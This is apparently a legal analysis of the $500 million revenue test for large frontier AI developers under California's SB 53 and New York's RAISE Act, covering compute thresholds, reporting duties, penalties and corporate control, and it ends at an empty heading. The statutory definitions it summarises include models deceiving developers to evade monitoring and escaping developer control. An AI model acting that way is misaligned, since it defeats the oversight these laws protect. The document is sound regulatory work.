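# The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

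## The two laws and what changes at $500 million

California and New York have each enacted a law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both require the companies that train these models to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and the companies under the same control had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers must meet considerably more requirements than smaller ones. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the RAISE Act reserves its "most onerous requirements", and the civil enforcement that goes with them, for this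 group. SB 53 also reserves its most demanding requirements and their civil enforcement for large frontier developers.

### Origins, purpose and enforcement

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days after the signing, the law firm DLA Piper predicted in a note to clients, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), that it would be the broadest transparency law for AI developers in the United States. In the law's opening findings, which appear in AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature said that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The state would therefore make reporting mandatory and uniform. New York's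 legislature later adopted nearly the same finding.

New York took longer to settle its text. According to the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. Her approval depended on agreed amendments. According to the signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the bill placed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amending bill, S. 8828, on 27 March 2026. It replaced the original article with a new one that uses much of California's wording. The most important change for this report is in the definition of a large developer, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More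 Closely with California* explains was based on computing power in the first version and is based on revenue in the amended one. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 therefore refer to a different test. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Each state has one office that receives reports and an attorney general who can sue. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), in New York. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

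DIGIT may also adopt rules to implement the whole RAISE Act, which on a natural reading would let it define terms that the Act leaves undefined. By contrast, SB 53 authorises regulations only on federal incident-reporting standards that could stand in for California's own. California may yet legislate again. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. These proposals do not themselves change SB 53.

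Neither law requires state approval of a model before release. New York's comes closest, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration.

### Computing power first, then revenue

Both statutes define a "foundation model" as an AI model that has broad training data, general-purpose output and the capacity to be adapted to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage would exceed the threshold alone.

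A frontier developer is a person, in practice usually a company, that has trained such a model or begun to train one. A company that intends to use that much computing power can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, regardless of its revenue. It can be hard to say which company in a corporate group "trained" a model.

Under both laws, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates "collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The definition is worded identically in SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's text of S. 8828. Neither statute has a term for frontier developers at or below that threshold, so this report calls them "smaller frontier developers."

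A business of any size stays outside both laws until it trains a frontier model, and several of the duties enacted in SB 53 bind every frontier developer, not only large ones. Short accounts of the laws tend to miss one of these points. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes large frontier developers simply as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would require a supermarket chain of that size to register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically turn the buyer into a developer. It is just as common to overlook the duties that apply to all frontier developers. The California Legislature's own digest of SB 53 (2025) presented the bill as a set of requirements for large developers.

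The RAISE Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, as well as the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project. SB 53 has no location requirement or academic exemption.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties in both laws refer back to "catastrophic risk", and the term is narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

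- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside a foundation model. They also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

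Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", a category that is narrower still and covers four kinds of event. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The second is tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the third is losing control of a model, but these two count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

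### The duties in each tier

The table compares the SB 53 text in AGORA's copy with the amended RAISE Act.

| Who owes it | Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Basic transparency report | On its website, no later than the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
| Every frontier developer | Critical safety incident report | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | To DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
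| Every frontier developer | Warning of imminent death or serious physical injury | To a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours | Same |
| Every frontier developer | Truthfulness about catastrophic risk | No materially false or misleading statement about the risk or its management | Same |
| Every frontier developer | Whistleblower protection | No retaliation, no gagging contracts, notice of rights to covered employees | None in the Act |
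| Large frontier developers only | Frontier AI framework | Write, publish and follow it; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same, but the framework must describe the developer's practice "in detail" |
| Large frontier developers only | Fuller transparency report | Adds summaries of risk assessments, their results, the part outside evaluators played and other steps under the framework | Same |
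| Large frontier developers only | Summaries of risk from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | To DIGIT every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts |
| Large frontier developers only | Truthfulness about the framework | No materially false or misleading statement about carrying it out or complying with it | Same |
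| Large frontier developers only | Anonymous internal reporting channel | Required | None in the Act |
| Large frontier developers only | Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement naming the developer's owners; a share of the state's costs |

The basic transparency report is a light duty, and an ordinary product page would come close to meeting it. The report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer that already puts these in a system card or model card, the technical document that often accompanies a release, has complied.

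The framework is a much heavier requirement. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets the capability thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer, not the state, chooses the thresholds, and once it publishes the framework, it is legally required to follow it. A vague framework is therefore easier to comply with than an exacting one, which may explain why New York insists on detail.

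The tiers differ most over models that a developer keeps for its own use. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A smaller frontier developer that uses its frontier model only in-house therefore doesn't have to publish anything under either law, and must report to the state only if an incident occurs. A large frontier developer must send the state regular summaries of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from in-house use. In New York, these are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's account of current DFS guidance.

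The public will see little of what the states receive. Both laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year from 1 January 2027, and DIGIT must do the same from 1 January 2028.

### Whistleblowers in California

SB 53 also added a chapter of whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code, and most of them bind every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency chapter, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. Nor may it use a contract to prevent these reports.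 It must also tell these employees about their rights. The rules cover risks from any foundation model, including a frontier developer's less powerful ones.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can raise such concerns anonymously. The person who raised a concern gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors, except any the employee has accused, see the disclosures and responses at least once a quarter.

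Employees can sue a developer in either tier. A successful plaintiff may recover attorney's fees, and the court can order temporary relief while the case runs. Once the employee shows that protected activity probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

### Civil penalties stop at the same line

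The penalty provisions in both laws apply to large frontier developers. New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) allows the Attorney General to sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, penalizes large frontier developers for the same four failures, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. In both states the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

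Two of those four failures concern duties that every frontier developer owes in full, reporting incidents and being truthful about catastrophic risk, and a third includes the basic transparency report. But only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties. Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model, and in the preceding year one had $499 million in revenue and the other $501 million. Both have a critical safety incident and neither reports it. The company with $501 million risks a penalty of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. The other has broken the same provision but faces no civil penalty under either section. New York also has a separate daily penalty for failures involving the disclosure statement, but only large developers have to file that statement.

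A single penalty is modest for a company just over the threshold. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of $500 million, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue, and a $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent, or a little over two days. But if a developer missed four quarterly summaries, and a court treated each as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, the total would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, or 0.8 and 2 percent of revenue. Neither statute says how to count violations, so these totals rest on an interpretation of the text. The maximums do not rise with revenue. For a company with $50 billion a year in revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.006 percent, and the risk of public embarrassment probably matters more.

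### What remains for a smaller developer

Both statutes impose mandatory duties on smaller frontier developers, and a lawyer could not properly advise a client to ignore them. But the statutes give public authorities little power to enforce those duties. Neither transparency chapter expressly authorizes the Attorney General to seek a court order against a smaller developer, and the RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits over its violations.

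Other laws may fill part of the gap. Both statutes preserve rights and remedies that exist elsewhere, and National Law Review advises companies that they may need to consider separate claims or enforcement authorities. For example, a smaller developer that misled customers or investors about the dangers of its model could be sued for fraud or deceptive practices. It is less clear whether an attorney general could use a general consumer-protection statute to punish a missed incident report, and neither statute resolves this.

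In California, the whistleblower chapter is the strongest remaining enforcement tool against smaller developers. It protects a safety employee who tells the Attorney General that the company hid an incident. If the company then dismisses that employee, it can be sued over the dismissal, though the hidden incident carries no civil penalty under SB 53.

A smaller developer whose revenue passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large one for 2027, and must then publish a framework and, if its models have a connection to New York, file a registration. The penalty sections apply to a large frontier developer that "fails" to do something, so the better reading is that they cover only failures that happened while the company was a large developer.

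### The questions in order

The affiliates whose revenue counts are those of the developer, and nobody can list them before settling which company that is. A company's counsel, or an official checking the answer, therefore has to take the questions in this order:

1. Has anyone in the group trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning? For the RAISE Act, does anyone develop, deploy or operate that model at least partly in New York?
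2. Which person or company trained it?
3. Who controls that developer, whom does it control, and who shares a controller with it?
4. Which receipts of those companies are "annual gross revenues", and for which calendar year?
5. Does the total exceed $500 million, and if so, what must the developer file and what evidence should it keep to support the answer?

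## Finding the frontier developer within a company group

The revenue test applies only to frontier developers, so counsel for a corporate group must first identify the legal entity that trained the model. Both statutes add the revenue of affiliates (companies linked by control) to the developer's own, but they do not add the affiliates' computing. A company does not become a frontier developer merely because a sister company is one.

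### What the definition requires

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the official text of SB 53, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the 10^26 threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording apart from a cross-reference.

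The definition has to mention intention because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and no such model exists when a run begins. Neither statute addresses a change of plan. Suppose a company starts a run intending to use 2 × 10^26 operations, then stops at 4 × 10^25 and abandons the model. It has not used enough computing and no longer intends to, so on the most natural reading it ceases to be a frontier developer. A company that planned to stop at 8 × 10^25 and then decides to continue past 10^26 probably becomes one when it makes that decision, before the run crosses the threshold. In either case, training plans and orders for computing capacity would be the obvious evidence of what the company intended. National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum on whether the RAISE Act covers them.

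Neither statute defines "train". This usually causes no difficulty, because one company employs the researchers, controls the chips, decides when to stop the run and owns the result. But corporate groups often split these roles among several companies. The words "has used" and "to train" fit the company that directs the run and uses the chips for its own purposes better than a sister company that only holds the intellectual property. Either statute could have made ownership the test, and the RAISE Act does refer to ownership elsewhere, requiring a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes.

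### Who counts as a person

The RAISE Act defines "person" to include individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, corporations, limited liability companies and several other forms. The list ends with any other nongovernmental organization or "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's transparency chapter defines twelve terms, but "person" is not one of them.

Other California statutes include groups. Public.Law's *Revenue and Taxation Code section 60008* reproduces a tax definition of "person" that ends with any "group or combination acting as a unit". SB 53 has no such clause, which gives a company a limited argument that the legislature knew how to include groups and chose not to. The argument would be stronger if SB 53 listed entities and left out groups, but it has no list, and courts must construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A corporation is surely a person in both states,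 but only New York expressly includes an informal group.

The difference matters most when companies train a model together. Suppose two independent companies pool their chips for a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and each supplies half. In New York, they are very likely acting in concert, which makes them one person that has used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Their revenue might then count as the developer's own without proof that either company controls the other, though the Act does not say this explicitly. In California, the Attorney General would have to argue either that the collaboration is itself a person, perhaps as a partnership, or that each company used the computing power of the whole run because it took part in all of it. The second argument is reasonable because both sets of chips were adjusting the same model. If the companies had set up a joint-venture company to carry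 out the run, that company would be the frontier developer in either state.

### Adding up the computing

Both the original training run and later stages of training count towards the 10^26 total. The statutes list fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the loophole that such a rule closes, in which a developer trains a model with less compute than the threshold, then trains it further, again using less than the threshold amount. Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal measure with the same 10^26 figure, did not make clear whether the second stage counted. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act it does, at least when the same developer carries out both stages.

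Some computing probably falls outside the rule. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one, but the larger model's training is not part of the new model's original run, and the new model is not a modified version of the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation could reduce the computing needed by up to about ten times. They also note that the European Union's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic training data towards its own threshold, which neither state's list mentions. Reinforcement learning is on the list, so the computing used to generate answers throughout that process should count too, because the model learns from them.

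The statutes are harder to apply when one company trains a base model and another modifies it. In one case, firm A trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and firm B, an unrelated company, adds 5 × 10^25. In another, B adds 10^24 operations to a base model on which A has already used 1.2 × 10^26. There are two main ways to read the statutes. On a whole-history reading, B's total includes all the computing that went into the model, whoever did it. On an own-computing reading, B must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, or intend to, to be a frontier developer.

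| Case | Whole-history reading | Own-computing reading |
|---|---|---|
| A uses 6 × 10^25; B adds 5 × 10^25 | The total is 1.1 × 10^26. B is a frontier developer and A is not. | B has used 5 × 10^25. Neither firm is a frontier developer. |
| A uses 1.2 × 10^26; B adds 10^24 | The total is 1.21 × 10^26. A and B are both frontier developers. | B has used 10^24. Only A is a frontier developer. |

The whole-history reading relies on the counting rule, which includes "the original training run" without requiring that the developer performed it. Davis Polk's description of the rule is similarly general, covering original runs and later training applied to a preceding model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to that rule, so B arguably "has used" whatever the rule counts. This reading also avoids an odd result in the first case, where the own-computing reading leaves no developer responsible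 for a model above the threshold.

In the second case, the whole-history reading would require B to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, even though B increased the model's computing by less than 1 percent. The same would apply to anyone else who fine-tuned the same base. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, on one website at the end of 2024. If a base model that popular were above 10^26 operations, the whole-history reading could turn thousands of small firms and hobbyists into frontier developers. That would go against the legislature's aim, stated in SB 53's findings, of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

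The own-computing reading is also easier to apply. B knows how much computing it plans to use, but may have no way to find out how much A used, because many developers do not publish the figure. Ease of application also matters under SB 53, which requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether developers can determine their status before training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited public comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026. It can only recommend changes, so the present wording stands until the legislature amends it.

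A court might take a middle position and ask whether B's changes were substantial enough to count as training a new model. The word "material" gives some support for this, although neither statute sets a numerical threshold for it. For the federal threshold, Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 percent of the computing used to train the original model. They calculated that a model's measured error has to fall by about 2 percent before one can be confident that the improvement is real, and that this takes about 14.4 percent more training. B's addition is 83 percent of the base in the first case and 0.8 percent in the second. If a court or regulator used the 15 percent threshold to decide who had trained the model, B would be a frontier developer only in the first case. That outcome seems sensible, and DIGIT could try to reach it through rulemaking, but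 it is not in the text of either law.

SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is of limited help in answering this question. It expressly treated a fine-tuned version of a model already above 10^26 operations as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's account of the bill, B would not have produced a new covered model in either case. The legislature left this rule out of SB 53, perhaps because it wanted to count all fine-tuning, or perhaps because it thought the words "the person has used" already covered the issue of other people's models.

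The own-computing reading is better on balance, and clearly better in the second case. B's position in the first case is less safe. A firm in that position with more than $500 million in revenue risks penalties if a court rejects this reading, so its lawyers should probably advise it to prepare as though the laws apply. National Law Review similarly cautions companies that fine-tuning and material modifications "require closer assessment".

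### Contractors, parents and hosts

Contracts can also make it unclear which company is the frontier developer. Suppose a bank pays an AI laboratory to train a model to the bank's specifications with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the bank will own the result. The laboratory has trained a frontier model, and the bank may have "initiated the training" of one. That phrase could cover only a company that has started its own training run and not finished it, or it could also cover a customer that causes another company to start one. If the bank approves the design, pays for the computing and can stop the run, it is hard to argue that the bank has not used computing power to train a model, and both companies should expect to be frontier developers. A customer that only pays for early access to a model the laboratory was going to train anyway has a much stronger argument that it is not a frontier developer.

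A parent that orders its subsidiary to train a model is in a similar position to the bank. The subsidiary is a frontier developer if its staff carry out the run, and the parent may be one too if it made the important decisions. Which company is the developer often makes no difference to the revenue test, because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries are all affiliates of one another, and their combined revenue is the same whichever company counsel starts from. It can change the result when outside investors share control of one of the companies. It also determines which company must publish the documents, whose statements about catastrophic risk must be truthful, and which company the Attorney General would sue.

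Davis Wright Tremaine advises that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, deploys, licenses or hosts a model that someone else developed, or builds applications on it. A cloud provider that rents out chips for a training run should also fall outside the definition if the customer directs the run. A licensee that fine-tunes the model is no longer only using it, and is in the same position as firm B.

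Hosting a model does not appear to expose a cloud provider to New York's daily penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement. The penalty is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The wording could still worry a host, because the penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state, and a cloud provider does in some sense operate the models on its servers. The Act never defines "large frontier model", and the phrase looks like a drafting slip.

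### New York's territorial limit and exemptions

Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act by where a model is developed, made available or operated, rather than by where its developer is based. A developer based in Texas or France can therefore be covered, and a New York headquarters is not enough by itself. Davis Wright Tremaine summarises the law as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. The text is broader, because developing or operating a model there also meets the territorial test. Engineers who work on a model in Manhattan are developing it partly in the state, even if no customer there can use it. A model that a company runs only for its own New York staff is also operating in the state.

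Section 1425 also does not specify who must deploy or operate the model. If a developer lets anyone download its model, other people may run it in New York, and the section's wording would cover this. Refusing New York customers would then not be enough to keep the model outside the Act.

SB 53 has no equivalent limit, so Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply outside California. The law does not specify what connection to the state, if any, a developer needs.

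New York exempts the state's universities only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. If a university trained a frontier model to sell access to it, the exemption would probably not apply. It also would not protect a company that trained a model jointly with the university. A university in Massachusetts would have no exemption if its frontier model were used in New York. The exemption for the Empire AI consortium is broader, since it does not depend on what the consortium is doing, but it also has no provision for corporate partners.

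SB 53 has neither exemption, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government body. The RAISE Act has no similar clause.

### A status with no stated end

A person that "has trained" a frontier model with enough computing power meets the definition of a frontier developer, and neither statute specifies when that status ends. A company that retires or sells the model has still trained it. The words also seem to include models trained before the laws took effect. A buyer that does no further training has not trained the model.

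Revenue, by contrast, is tested again each calendar year. Suppose a company trained a frontier model in 2026, when it had $200 million in revenue, and then moved into another business. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2030, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2031, even if it has trained nothing for five years and the money came from something unrelated to AI. How much it would then have to do depends on what happened to the model. If it still uses the model, it can describe that use in its framework and its summaries of risk from internal use. If it deleted the model years ago, it would have very little to put in them, but the text contains no exception for a developer with no frontier models left.

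## Deciding which companies are affiliates

After identifying the frontier developer, counsel has to identify its affiliates, whose revenue counts together with the developer's. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define an affiliate in the same words, as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" a specified person, directly or through one or more intermediaries. In the revenue test, the specified person is the frontier developer.

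An affiliate's revenue counts toward the test, but the duties stay with the developer. Neither statute has a rule for counting only a share of an affiliate's revenue, so a lab with no revenue of its own becomes a large frontier developer if its parent had $501 million in revenue. A lab's status can therefore depend entirely on whether one investor controls it, and neither statute defines control.

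### Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies

The clearest affiliate is a parent company that controls most of the votes in the developer, either directly or through other companies. Suppose a media group owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a lab, and every share has one vote. The media group's financial interest in the lab is only 36 percent, but it controls the lab through an intermediary because it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the lab's other shareholders.

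The revenue of companies that the developer controls also counts. If a lab has $300 million in revenue and its overseas sales subsidiary has another $250 million from outside customers, the total is $550 million, so the lab is a large developer even though neither company passes $500 million alone.

Sister companies are the easiest affiliates to miss because they may have no dealings with the developer. Suppose an investment fund owns 55 percent of a lab with $90 million in revenue and 70 percent of a payments company with $430 million. The lab and the payments company are under common control, and their combined revenue is $520 million, excluding any revenue from the fund itself.

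A business connection to a lab does not by itself make a company an affiliate. If a lab and a carmaker jointly control a robotics venture, the venture is an affiliate of the lab, but the carmaker is not, because neither company controls the other and no one controls both. If the carmaker and a bank jointly controlled the lab instead, both would be affiliates of the lab, even if they had no other connection to each other.

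### One founder with several companies

An individual can be the controller of a group, since the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act includes individuals in its definition of "person". Suppose a founder holds 70 percent of the votes in a lab with $40 million in revenue and 80 percent of the votes in a clothing company with $600 million. The two companies have no parent company and own no shares in each other. But the founder controls both, so they are under common control, and their combined revenue of $640 million makes the lab a large frontier developer. The founder is also an affiliate, although whether a salary or dividends would be "annual gross revenues" is a separate question.

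SB 53 probably has the same effect, even though it does not define "person". It requires developers to give "a natural person" a way to contact them, which suggests that "person" is a wider term covering both people and organizations. SB 53 also lacks the limits that other California laws use to exclude individuals. *CA Fin Code Section 31032* defines affiliates similarly but covers any person "(other than a natural person)", and *CA Corp Code § 150* (2019) links only corporations to one another.

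A person who is chief executive of a lab and sits on the board of a bank does not obviously control either company, because shareholders or fellow directors can usually outvote or remove that person. For companies that deal in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation has proposed an explicit rule that no individual controls a company "solely on account of being a director, officer, or employee" (*Proposed Regulations Under the Digital Financial Assets Law*). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has this exception, but a court would probably reach a similar result from the ordinary meaning of control.

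Affiliation is harder to decide when two companies have a group of owners in common. For example, the same five venture funds might together hold most of the votes in a lab and in a large software company, with no fund holding more than 15 percent of either. California's campaign-finance law addresses a comparable problem in section 82015.5 of the California Legislature's *2019 California Code* (2019), which counts political contributions from different entities together if they are "directed or controlled by a majority of the same persons". SB 53 has no such rule. In New York, the five funds could be a single person if they are a "group of persons acting in concert", and that person would then control both companies. Owning shares in the same two companies would not prove that the funds were acting in concert, but an agreement to vote together would be much stronger evidence.

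### The missing definition

Neither the transparency chapter of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) nor the RAISE Act defines "control." Both laws use the word elsewhere, but there it refers to people's control over AI models, as when a model evades its developer's control.

As of December 2026, neither DIGIT nor any California agency appears to have published a test of control for these laws. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes a developer's affiliates under SB 53 as "potentially including major investors", but does not specify how major an investor has to be. The size of an investment is a poor guide to control, since $5 billion would buy only 1 percent of a company worth $500 billion. The coverage memorandum that National Law Review recommends also includes affiliate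 revenue, which a company can't calculate without choosing a test of control.

DIGIT could choose a test for affiliates in New York by making a rule. In California, a court would have to settle the meaning unless the legislature amended the law. The two states could therefore adopt different tests, and the same lab could be a large frontier developer in only one of them.

### Tests from other laws

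When a statute leaves a term undefined, lawyers usually look at how other statutes and regulations define it. In this case, those definitions differ on how much power an investor needs over a company for the two to count as affiliates.

The best-known test of control is in Rule 405 of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which defines control as the direct or indirect power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. Section 160 of California's Corporations Code has nearly the same definition as its general rule, and so does 23 NYCRR 500, the cybersecurity regulation that DFS applies to the banks, insurers and other financial companies it supervises.

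This test has the strongest case. The affiliate definition in the two AI laws closely follows the one in Rule 405, and courts often presume that a legislature that borrows a familiar legal phrase intends its familiar meaning. The test is also close to what most people would understand by control. In New York, another advantage is that DFS, which houses DIGIT, already works with it.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) has also used affiliates to measure a company's size. In its *Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2022), one test for additional cybersecurity duties was whether a company had more than $1 billion in gross annual revenue in each of the last two fiscal years, including revenue from "all of its affiliates". The final version, from 2023, counts only affiliates that share information systems or cybersecurity resources with the company. The RAISE Act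 has no similar limit, so an affiliate counts even if it shares no systems or resources with the lab.

The power-to-direct test is weak because it depends on facts that people can dispute. In 2024, a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk had controlled Tesla for the purpose of his own pay award, although he held only about 22 percent of its shares. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025, in a decision about the remedy. Deciding whether Musk had control took a full trial, so a small lab may struggle to classify its investors from a shareholder agreement.

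California's proposed digital-assets regulation defines control as either the power to direct a company's management and policies or the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of its voting securities. An investor who meets the voting test has control even without the power to direct the company. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation explained in its *Initial Statement of Reasons for Regulations Under Digital Financial Assets Law* that the definition is consistent with those in other laws it carries out, including section 1250 of the state's Financial Code.

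*Financial Code section 1470*, part of California's banking law, gives the 25 percent test some support. It defines an affiliate in almost exactly the words of SB 53 and takes its definition of control from section 1250. The state could argue that these words therefore already carry a 25 percent test in California. The developer could reply that the test comes from the cross-reference to section 1250, which the legislature did not include in SB 53, and this seems the stronger argument.

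The laws also have different purposes. A financial regulator wants to know who could influence a company before trusting it with other people's money, so a broad definition of affiliate makes sense. SB 53's revenue test is meant to identify "well-resourced frontier developers", according to the section that tells the California Department of Technology how to review the definitions. An investor with 27 percent of the votes may have enormous revenue, but the lab cannot spend it unless the investor agrees.

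Anyone with an accurate list of shareholders can apply the 25 percent test and get a definite answer. The department must consider simplicity and outside verification in its review, so it has a good reason to recommend a numerical test, but the current law does not contain one.

A majority-ownership test, set at more than 50 percent, is just as easy to apply and much less likely to catch a passive investor. California uses this test in several places, including the campaign-finance section, which defines "majority owned" as more than 50 percent. The state's consumer privacy law is a closer comparison because it also has a threshold for annual gross revenues in the preceding calendar year. That law's definition of control, in Section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, includes ownership of more than 50 percent of any class of voting shares.

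The privacy law also covers control "in any manner over the election of a majority of the directors" and the power to exercise a controlling influence over management. It therefore supports treating a majority of the votes as sufficient but not necessary for control. Section 160 of the Corporations Code also supports this reading, because it uses a majority-vote test only for a few listed sections and the power to direct management everywhere else.

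A pure majority test would also produce strange results. For example, a founder with 45 percent of the votes and a contractual right to appoint most of the board would not count as controlling the lab, even though nobody else could run it against the founder's wishes.

Section 912 of New York's Business Corporation Law restricts certain deals between a company and a large shareholder after a takeover. It defines control as the power to direct management and policies, and presumes that anyone who owns 10 percent or more of the voting stock has that power. The shareholder can rebut the presumption with evidence. California's proposed digital-assets regulation has a similar presumption for anyone with 10 percent of a licensed company's voting securities.

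A presumption is useful when the facts are in private agreements that an official cannot see, because it gives the company a reason to produce them. But Section 912 is part of New York's law on takeovers, and nothing in the RAISE Act extends its presumption to AI developers. An attorney general seeking a civil penalty would ordinarily have to prove that the developer was large, and a court is unlikely to shift that burden to the developer unless the legislature tells it to.

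Ten percent is also a low threshold. As many as ten shareholders could each hold 10 percent of the same company, and the law would presume that each of them controlled it. By comparison, at most four could each hold 25 percent, and only one could hold a majority.

"Control" in both AI laws is best read as the power to direct a company's management and policies. A majority of the votes will nearly always meet this test. A 25 percent stake does not meet it automatically, but is large enough that counsel should look closely at how the other votes are distributed and at the investor's contractual rights. A lab that relies on this interpretation takes some risk until a regulator or court agrees with it.

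### One investor and four stakes

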